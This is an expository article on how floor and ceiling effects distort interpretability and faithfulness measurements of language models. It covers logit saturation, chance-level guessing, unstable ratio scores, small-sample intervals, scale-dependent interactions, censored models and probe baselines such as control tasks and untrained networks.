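# Floor and ceiling effects in interpretability and faithfulness measurements

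## What floor and ceiling effects are, and what the measurements try to show

Floor and ceiling effects are distortions that appear when a measurement comes close to the end of its scale. In a floor effect, scores are so near the lowest informative value that they no longer reflect real differences. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. Suppose a psychologist gives preschool children an IQ test written for adults. Some of the children reason much better than others, but nearly every item is too hard for nearly every child, so most of them score at or near the lowest result the test can report, which is 40 on many adult tests. A test made for small children would reveal these differences.

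Scores that cluster at one end of a scale can still be accurate. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) gives the example of healthy people who repeatedly rate their negative emotions. Their ratings cluster at the bottom of the scale, and one reason is that they feel few such emotions. A rating at the bottom may be accurate, or the scale may fail to separate a calm person from an even calmer one, and nobody can tell which from the rating alone.

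*Ceiling and Floor Effects*, a section of Cohen's (1995) textbook *Experimental Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to computer programs. A panel of judges gave Mycin, an early medical program that recommended treatments for infections, and a group of human experts roughly 65% of the available marks each. Cohen concludes that they performed about equally well. Had both received about 100%, that conclusion would not follow, because the better of the two would have had no room to score higher. Cohen attributes the ceiling to the test problems, since a program can do very well on one particular set of problems without being a very good program. A small language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next) can likewise be at ceiling on grammar questions and at floor on algebra.

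The lowest informative accuracy is seldom zero. On a test with four equally likely options, a model that guesses without using the question still gets 25% right on average. This score is called the chance level, and differences between models that all score near it mean little. A model's capability regime on a task is the range in which it performs: near chance, intermediate or near perfect.

Headroom is the distance a score can still move in the direction the experimenter is looking for. A model with 40% accuracy on the four-option test has 60 points of headroom for an improvement. It has only 15 for damage, because guessing scores 25% and accuracy falls below that only if the errors become systematic. Cohen gives an example where lower numbers are better. A simulated fire brigade needs about 20 hours to contain a fire, and under any schedule 19 of those go to noticing the fire, choosing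 a plan, driving the bulldozers out and cutting the fireline. A new scheduling algorithm that saves 30 minutes looks like a failure against the 20-hour total, but it has saved half of the one hour it could save.

### The example task, and how logits become probabilities

Research on the internals of language models often uses a small task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied it in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt names two people and stops before the last word, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the task is convenient because the answer is a single token (the unit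 of text a model reads and writes, here a whole word), which makes scoring easy, and because experimenters can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way.

A language model does not output a word directly. Its last step produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

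p(token) = e^(logit of the token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

If a model with a toy vocabulary of three words gives logits of 5 to "Mary", 2 to "John" and 4 to "the", softmax turns them into rounded probabilities of 71%, 4% and 26%. If the logit of "the" rises to 6 and the others stay the same, the probability of "Mary" falls to 27%, but "Mary" is still about 20 times as probable as "John". The logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer (here "Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer (here "John"), is 3 in both cases. This stability is one attraction of the logit difference. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026)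 notes that researchers often use it as their readout when they analyse circuits.

When a model has only two possible outputs, the difference between their logits determines the probability of each. A difference of 0 gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, 4 gives 98% and 6 gives 99.8%. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 therefore adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that further change in the model's internal evidence hardly changes its output. Saturation is one of several reasons bounded scores lose information near their limits.

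### What researchers read from each measurement

Most measurements in this field try to assess faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation. People cannot judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because they would need to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out.

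Researchers therefore rely on experiments, in which they change something and record how the output responds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution, meaning a set of relevance scores for parts of the input, as faithful if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a set tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. If every effect is smaller than the tolerance, even an attribution that gives zero to everything meets the first condition.

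A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers usually take a high score to mean that the model represents the property, and a low score to mean that the property is absent or present only in an unusable form. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a high score does not show whether the model uses the information, and asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on a crude baseline's score and on the best possible score. Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), defines a reference point for each comparison. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs predicts, the ceiling is what the full input could predict, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe that scores 0.6, where 1 is perfect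 prediction, has covered an eighth of the headroom if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, but ten elevenths if the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.65.

**Input attribution.** An attribution method marks the input words that mattered most for the output, and the usual check is to delete words and run the model again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two scores for this. Comprehensiveness is the probability of the model's original prediction minus its probability after the marked words are deleted. A high value counts as evidence that the words influenced the prediction, and a low value as evidence that they did not. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. Sufficiency is the same subtraction with only the marked words kept. A low value is better here because it means that those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. If a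 model gives a film review a 95% probability of being negative, 40% without the word "dull" and 90% with only "dull", comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05.

Ablation and activation patching change a model's internal activations. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. They conclude that the component matters for the task if performance collapses, and that it doesn't if performance stays the same.

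*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that activation patching is more selective because the replacement comes from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. For the flowers sentence, the second prompt could be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for ...", where the answer is "John". The experimenter runs the second prompt and saves its activations, then runs the first prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives the standard reading of the result. If the output shifts towards "John", the activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and if the output doesn't change, that information lies elsewhere. Copying from the altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other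 direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a null result in the necessity test can understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. To test a circuit for IOI, Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside it, replacing each activation with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. If the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model, they call it faithful, a narrower use of the word than the general one. A low score means that the circuit lacks something necessary. A circuit with a high score can still include superfluous parts or leave out backup parts,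 so they test for those separately.

Many models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before the final answer, and readers tend to take it as an account of how the model got there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) test this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an immediate answer, or by planting a mistake in one sentence and letting the model continue from there. A changed answer suggests that the model was relying on the text, while an unchanged one suggests that the reasoning was post hoc, written when the conclusion was already settled. They present each test as ruling out one kind of failure, and they grant that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies both tests across languages and scores the change in the answer's probability and log-probability. In another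 test, researchers add a hint to the answer to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They take frequent mentions as a sign that the reasoning discloses what drove the answer, and rare mentions as a sign that it leaves out real causes.

### Three scores that can each reach a limit

Each of these experiments involves at least three quantities with their own limits: the model's accuracy on the task, the output that the experimenter reads (a probability, a logit difference, a chosen answer), and the explanation score computed from it. A model can have near-perfect accuracy without giving the right answer a probability near 1. On IOI, for example, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, so its accuracy by that measure is at ceiling. But the average probability of the right name is only 49%, because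 other words can also follow "for", so it can still rise or fall substantially. Measured accuracy also depends on the prompts and scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses its own and reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model.

The mismatch can also go the other way, with accuracy at chance and the output probability near its maximum. This happens if a model answers "A" to every question of a four-option exam with 99% probability, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the options. Its answer is still "A" whenever the reasoning is cut off, so the truncation test returns its lowest possible value. A model that picks each answer at random also has 25% accuracy, but none of its probabilities is near a limit. When the experimenter cuts off its reasoning and asks again, the answer differs three times out of four, so this model appears to rely heavily on its reasoning.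 Neither model works through the questions, so neither truncation result shows how a model does so.

An explanation score can also reach its limit when the model's task accuracy does not. A probe may recover parts of speech almost perfectly from a model whose accuracy on the task of interest is 60%, because parts of speech are easy to predict from the words alone.

Cohen's textbook describes the same ambiguity in a comparison where simple and sophisticated classification programs scored within two or three points of each other on a standard collection of datasets. The datasets may have been typical and the programs really that similar, or the better programs may have been at ceiling, in which case harder data would show a larger gap. Cohen also remarks that it is much easier to fail to demonstrate an influence than to demonstrate one. In interpretability, "no effect" or a "perfect score"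 can likewise reflect either the model or only the limits of the scale. If patching a component has no effect, the component may be irrelevant to the task, or the probability may have been so close to 1 that no single component could have moved it visibly. If a circuit recovers all of a model's performance, it may contain the whole mechanism, or the model may have performed so little above chance that almost any circuit would have matched it.

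## Why bounded scores lose information near their limits

At least five mechanisms make a score less informative near the limits of its scale. Several often affect the same experiment, but they differ mathematically, and correcting for one can leave another in place or make it worse.

### Compression

With only two possible outputs, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, which gives the probability p of the correct answer from the logit difference z:

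p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of this function, the change in p per unit of z for a very small change in z, is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so lowering z by 0.1 logits lowers p by about 2.5 percentage points. At p = 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, and the same change in z lowers p by only about 0.1 points. The slope is equally small at p = 0.01. With a full vocabulary, p(1 − p) is the slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit if the other logits stay fixed.

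The slope describes small changes only. For larger ones it is safer to compute both end points. Suppose that ablating a certain component always lowers z by 2:

| z before | p before | p after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.80% | 0.25% | 1.55 |
| 0 | 50.00% | 11.92% | 38.08 |
| 2 | 88.08% | 50.00% | 38.08 |
| 4 | 98.20% | 88.08% | 10.12 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 98.20% | 1.55 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.75% | 0.21 |

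The component adds 2 logits in every row, but its effect on the probability ranges from 38 percentage points down to 0.2.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, treat the shrinking of gains near a bound as the core of a ceiling effect. They compare it to motion near the speed of light, where a further push hardly raises an object's speed. Their formal version maps a bounded score onto an unbounded scale, adds a fixed amount there and maps the result back. The resulting gain goes to zero as the starting score approaches the bound.

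Compression alone loses no information if the probability is exact, since we can convert p = 0.99753 back to z = 6. Rounding, noise and averaging do lose information. Rounded to whole percentages, every z above about 5.3 becomes 100%. Averaging loses more in practice. Suppose one prompt has z = 0, another has z = 6, and an ablation lowers z by 2 on both. The average probability falls by 19.8 points, and 96% of that fall comes from the first prompt. An average effect in probability therefore mostly describes the prompts on which the model was unsure.

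Recording only the model's chosen answer loses even more information. The answer changes only when z drops below zero, so an ablation that lowers z from 6 to 0.1 has the same measured effect as one that does nothing.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hold accuracy up. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

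accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

On a four-option multiple-choice test, the usual correction for guessing estimates the fraction of questions a model can answer without guessing as k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. A model with 28% accuracy has an estimated k of 4%. If the test has 500 questions, the model got 140 right, an estimated 20 without guessing and 120 by luck. Keeping only the correct answers for further study would therefore leave mostly lucky guesses.

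Even the 4% estimate is doubtful, because a model guessing at random would get 140 or more of the 500 questions right about 7% of the time. Such a model gets 125 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 9.7, so 140 is one and a half standard deviations above the average. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from roughly 24% to 32%, which corresponds to any k from zero to about 9%. An experimenter would need around 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a k of 4% from a k of zero.

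This matters for ablation because a weak model's accuracy has little room to fall. Suppose an intervention halves k, the share of answers a model knows. If k was 80%, accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, which is easy to detect. If k was 4%, accuracy falls only from 28% to 26.5%. Even removing all of the weak model's knowledge would lower its accuracy by only three points, and on 500 questions chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

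The formula also assumes that models guess evenly among the options, which they often don't. A model that always answers "A" scores 28% if "A" is correct for 28% of the questions, so its k is positive even though the score reflects no knowledge. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question and guesses between the other two scores 50%. The formula turns this into a k of one third, although the model has only partial knowledge of every answer. If accuracy falls below 25%, k is negative.

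### Ratios with a small denominator

Many explanation scores divide one effect by a total effect, such as the shift in logit difference from replacing the whole prompt, so 0% means none of the total effect and 100% means all of it. If patching one component shifts the logit difference by 0.3, the component accounts for 9% of a total effect of 3.5 logits but 600% of a total effect of 0.05 logits. Weak models tend to produce small denominators because a model near chance hardly distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. Small denominators have pushed some circuit scores to tens of thousands of percent.

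Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value or variance, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both scatter around zero, the mean of a thousand such ratios is as erratic as a single one.

The classic way to put a confidence interval on a ratio is Fieller's method. It keeps every candidate ratio r for which the measured numerator y minus r times the measured denominator x is statistically compatible with zero. In symbols, a 95% interval for large samples contains all r for which

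|y − r·x| / √(s_y² − 2r·s_xy + r²·s_x²) < 1.96

where s_y and s_x are the standard errors and s_xy is the covariance of the two estimates. Give both effects in the example a standard error of 0.1 and let their errors be independent. With a total effect of 3.5, the interval for the component's share runs from 3% to 14%. With a total effect of 0.05, it contains every value above 85% and every value below −169%. The experiment has ruled out a band of ratios in the middle and nothing else.

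Fieller's confidence interval for a ratio has two finite ends exactly when the denominator differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, the data allow a denominator close to zero and hence a ratio of almost any size, so Fieller's region is unbounded and can even cover the whole number line. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that people often find these regions counter-intuitive. However, Franz cites a mathematical result that any method which never returns unbounded limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method put it below 10.

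If researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, the confidence level of the intervals they report can be arbitrarily low. Franz advises that simpler methods, including the ordinary bootstrap (recomputing the ratio on many random resamples of the data), work well for 95% intervals if the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average.

The result also depends on how researchers average. They can compute a ratio for each example and average the ratios, or they can average the numerators and denominators first and divide once. If a component has an effect of 0.3 on each of two prompts, and the total effects are 3.5 and 0.05, the average of the ratios is 304%, while the ratio of the averages is 17%. In Franz's simulations, the average of individual ratios was much more variable and often biased. Trimming extreme values reduced the scatter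 but left the bias. Raising the sample size from 20 to 500 made the confidence intervals for this average less accurate, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

### Too few informative cases

A large test can contain very few cases that bear on a question. For example, GPT-2 small's 99.3% accuracy on IOI leaves about seven errors in 1,000 sentences. If a proposed circuit also reproduced the model's mistakes, that would be good evidence that it works in the same way. Suppose researchers check this and find that the circuit reproduces three of the seven.

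That is 43%, but the number means little. Wilson's interval, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence (unrelated to the logit difference). For three out of seven, the interval runs from 16% to 75%, so the data would fit both a circuit that copies 20% of the model's mistakes and one that copies 70%. For 300 out of 700, the interval would run from 39% to 47%, but the researchers would need 100,000 sentences to collect 700 errors from this model.

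Comparisons between explanations suffer even more. If a rival circuit reproduces none of the seven errors, the gap is 43 percentage points, and an exact test still gives a p-value of 0.19. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − q)^n, the chance of seeing no events if the event has probability q in each case, to 5% and solving for q. Zero failures in 500 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The approximation is too rough for very small samples, where the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is better. For the rival circuit, which copied none of the model's seven observed errors,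 the exact limit is 35%, so it might still copy a third of the model's errors in general.

A similar shortage occurs near the floor, but it is harder to see. Of the weak model's 140 correct answers in the guessing example, only about 20 carry information about how the model solves the task, and the experimenter cannot identify those 20 from the scores.

### Comparisons that depend on the scale

Researchers often want to compare effects, for instance to find out whether an ablation degrades a large model's performance less than a small one's. Statisticians call such a difference between effects an interaction. Loftus (1978) showed in *On interpretation of interactions* that many interactions present on one scale disappear on another.

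Loftus imagines a memory experiment in which people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of recall falls further in one condition, but this doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there. Recall probability is only an indicator of what the psychologist cares about, the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the curve that connects the two. Loftus draws four possible rising curves. Under two of them, the information declines faster in the condition where recall fell further. Under the third, it declines equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, it declines more slowly where recall fell further.

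Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. In their example of a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes from a starting speed of 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes from 60 km/h.

The 2-logit ablation in the table behaves the same way. In probability, it appears to reduce the score 25 times as much for the model at z = 0 as for the model at z = 6, but in logits the effect is the same for both. Equal changes in probability can also correspond to different changes in logits. A fall from 55% to 50% and a fall from 99% to 94% are both five points, but the first is 0.2 logits and the second is 1.8.

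An order-preserving change of scale cannot remove a crossover interaction. If an ablation lowers the large model's score from 90% to 70% and raises the small model's from 30% to 35%, the two effects will differ on any such scale, because one is a loss and the other a gain. Some other interactions can also be interpreted if we know the general shape of the curve relating the underlying scale to the score. For example, Loftus shows that if the curve flattens towards high scores, a gap between conditions that widens towards high scores must also widen on the underlying scale. This inference doesn't hold for a curve that flattens at both ends, such as the sigmoid.

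Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as one sign of this deeper problem, which also affects reaction times far from any limit. They add that some interactions are inevitable. After a long enough delay, everyone's recall approaches zero, so people who started higher must lose more, whatever their rate of forgetting. Likewise, enough damage brings any model down to chance. On a four-option test, a model with 90% accuracy would eventually lose 65 points and one with 40% accuracy would lose 15, even if the better model were no more fragile.

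A design with two factors at two levels each has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, say the problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales, and explanation scores are usually one or the other.

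Unlike Loftus's psychologist, people who study language models can read the logits directly and see how they changed. But logits are not necessarily the right scale for every question, because the relation between a component's activity and the logits can also be curved. Researchers who have only accuracy scores face the same problem as Loftus's psychologist, who could not observe the underlying quantity.

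### What significance tests do at a limit

Researchers usually compare averages with a t-test for two groups, or an analysis of variance (ANOVA) for several groups or factors. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated two groups of 50 values each and moved both towards a floor while keeping the underlying difference between them constant. They repeated this 10,000 times per setting, with six kinds of distribution, and ran similar simulations with three and four groups. In most of these cases, the tests went from almost always detecting the difference to almost never detecting it as the groups approached the floor. In designs with two factors, the floor effect made ANOVA miss interactions as well as main effects. ANOVA on the raw scores also detected interactions that did not exist on the underlying scale, in some cases where the floor effect was weak.

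A non-significant result near a score's limit is weak evidence that an intervention has no effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the ability of two models by half a logit each, and an experimenter measures each model's accuracy on 500 questions without the intervention and 500 other questions with it. If a model starts at 50%, its accuracy falls to about 38%, and a standard test detects the change about 98% of the time. If it starts at 99%, its accuracy falls to 98.4%, and the test detects the change only about 14% of the time, even though the intervention lowered ability by the same amount.

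Floor effects can also mislead tests designed to support the absence of a difference. In several of Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations, the estimated difference shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed as scores approached the floor. They regard this as the worst outcome because the estimate appears more precise as its error grows. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, often indicated that the groups were the same. A Bayesian version of the t-test came to favour "no difference" under every distribution they tried. The difference in raw points really had become small, but it would be wrong to conclude that the difference in the underlying quantity had shrunk too.

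Ceilings can also create false effects. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people taking the same test twice, as in an experiment that runs the same questions before and after an intervention. The true averages were equal, but the second set of true scores was one and a half times as spread out. The ceiling cut off more of the wider distribution, which lowered its average. With 100 people, a t-test reported a false difference in 18% of simulations when a tenth of the first scores were at the ceiling and in 46% when three tenths were, instead of the expected 5%. With 500 people and three tenths at the ceiling, the rate rose to 99%. Tests for interactions were affected even more. When both the outcome and one of its predictors had a ceiling, false-positive rates with 100 people reached 70% even though only a tenth of the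 predictor's scores were at the limit.

However, a ceiling does not always explain a missing effect. In 2008, Schnall and colleagues reported that people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A 2014 replication found no difference, and Schnall replied that too many of its participants had given the maximum rating. Šimkovic and Träuble fitted a model of the rating scale to both data sets and simulated an effect of the original size under the replication's stronger ceiling. They found that the effect would very probably still have been detectable. The same method can be used equally well for an ablation, to estimate how large an effect the measurement could have detected at that distance from the limit.

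### What a transformation or a censored model can repair

The logit transform, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid and so reverses the compression it causes. In Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations with continuous scores between 0 and 1, the transform removed the bias in the estimated difference, and the confidence interval widened near the floor instead of narrowing. They consider this about the best result an analysis can achieve, because the interval now reflects the real uncertainty.

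The same widening appears with accuracies. For 500 questions, the standard error on the logit scale is about 0.09 at 50% accuracy and 0.45 at 99%, so the transformed score is five times less precise near the ceiling, and its standard error shows this. At 0% or 100% the transform gives no finite number. The transform also has to come before averaging. In the earlier example with one prompt at z = 0 and one at z = 6, transforming the average probabilities would give an ablation effect of 0.9 logits, although the effect was 2 logits on both prompts. The transform does not correct for guessing either. Chance accuracy on a four-option test is 25%, which the logit function treats as an ordinary middling score. For scores that take only a few values, such as ratings from 0 to 7, Šimkovic and Träuble found little or no benefit from the transform, and for one such distribution rank-based tests did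 clearly better.

A censored-data model deals with a different kind of limit. The best known is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced. It assumes that every case has a true score y*, and that the test reports

y = y* if y* is below the ceiling b, and y = b otherwise

A Tobit model treats a score below the ceiling as exact and a score at the ceiling as a lower bound. Wang and Li compared this model with a standard t-test on real data from 96 young adults who recalled lists of 12 words. A third of them had a perfect score on one occasion and 42% did on the next. The t-test estimated an improvement of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model estimated 0.38 words (p = 0.045). In their simulations, the Tobit versions of the t-test kept false positives close to 5% throughout.

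The Tobit model estimates the hidden part of the distribution by assuming its shape. Wang and Li assume that the true scores are normally distributed, and they warn that the estimates may suffer if they are not. The fewer scores lie below the ceiling, the more the estimates depend on this assumption, and if every score is at the ceiling, the model cannot be fitted. The method can also fail to find a solution, as one of Wang and Li's two Tobit procedures did when they used the same recall data to test for an interaction.

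A Tobit model also assumes a hard limit, where the score equals the true value until it reaches the ceiling, then stays there. Probabilities approach their ceiling gradually, so the model fits them poorly. It also fits chance-level accuracy poorly, because a guessing model's 25% is an average of lucky and unlucky answers, with no true score hidden beneath it. Wang and Li make a related distinction for values such as zero alcohol use, where zero is the true amount. Likewise, a component whose effect is exactly zero may do nothing, but a Tobit model would treat that zero as a hidden negative effect.

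Šimkovic and Träuble conclude that analysis can at best replace a confident wrong answer with an uncertain one. Recovering the precision lost near the limit requires changing the measurement.

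## Probes and alignment maps that score high on untrained models

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activations for each word in a set of sentences, often about a thousand numbers per word, and pair them with labels from human annotators. They fit the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model, and then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

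A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers, so it can also respond to combinations of activations. With 1,024 activations and 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million. The usual training set for this task contains about 950,000 labelled words, so the MLP has more weights than training examples.

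A probe can predict parts of speech accurately whether or not the model has learned to represent them. Activations also contain information about which word the model is reading, and most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag is right about 90% of the time. A probe can imitate this table if it can recognise words from their activations, and it can beat the table if it also recognises neighbouring words and memorises which tags go with which combinations. Only about the top ten points of accuracy are therefore informative, even though random guessing among 45 tags would score far below 90%.

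### Cutting the probe's training data

An untrained model, whose weights are still random, is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing about language. Researchers also use this baseline to check attribution methods and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) applied it to LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. They trained some LSTMs on language modelling and others on tasks such as translation, and left some untrained. They then fitted MLP probes to all of them to predict parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe a word's role in the sentence.

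The table gives accuracies for the first layer of an untrained network and of their largest language model, with the lookup table for comparison.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained | Gap, trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
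| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging with all the data, the untrained network improves on the lookup table by more than half as much as the trained network does. With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the untrained network does worse than the lookup table, while the trained network's score drops by only two points.

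Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained networks were memorising word combinations, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activations. Probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained network, so untrained networks preserve the identity of surrounding words particularly well.

Scores are compressed near 100%, but that explains only part of the small gap at full data. On the logit scale, which corrects for this compression, the part-of-speech gap is about 0.7 with all the data and 1.8 with 1% of it, so the smaller training set also removed a second way of getting the right answer. Some rankings even reversed, which no change of scale could cause. The largest autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) scored 91.8% on parts of speech with the full data, below the untrained network's 93.7%, but with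 1% of the data it scored 80.1%, above the untrained network's 74.5%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. For a control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it for all occurrences of that word. "Store" might always count as an adverb and "bought" always as a plural noun. They draw the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

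selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs, with the following results for parts of speech.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are within 0.1 points of each other on the real task, but their selectivity ranges from 4.5 to 26. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it slightly lowered the MLPs' selectivity on this task.

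Selectivity also distinguished a trained layer from an untrained network when their accuracy was nearly the same. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors as input, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang reason that probes on the trained layer have less access to the identity of the word, so their accuracy must come from something the model learned.

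This reasoning is indirect because nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where the probe scored about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained network. The ceiling on the real task remains, but selectivity adds a second measurement that has room to vary. It reflects how easily a probe can memorise words from the activations, so a layer with a selectivity of 31 does not necessarily contain more grammatical information than one with a selectivity of 21.

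Choosing the most selective probe can also mean missing real information. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to predict which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. The MLP scored even higher, 93.0%, on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative, while the bilinear probe's was 6.6. They suggest that ELMo encodes some of this syntax in a form that a bilinear probe cannot read, which would be a reason to accept a less selective probe.

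*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but raises the main objection to control tasks, which is that their random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. A low control score shows that a probe is bad at this memorisation. It doesn't rule out that the probe works out real tags from context by itself, using information about neighbouring words that the model has merely passed along. The paper proposes control functions as an alternative.

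*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its method extracts a property by prompting the model, without training a separate classifier on the activations. It reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. A model's activations may make arbitrary facts about words easy to learn, in which case a high control score partly reflects the model.

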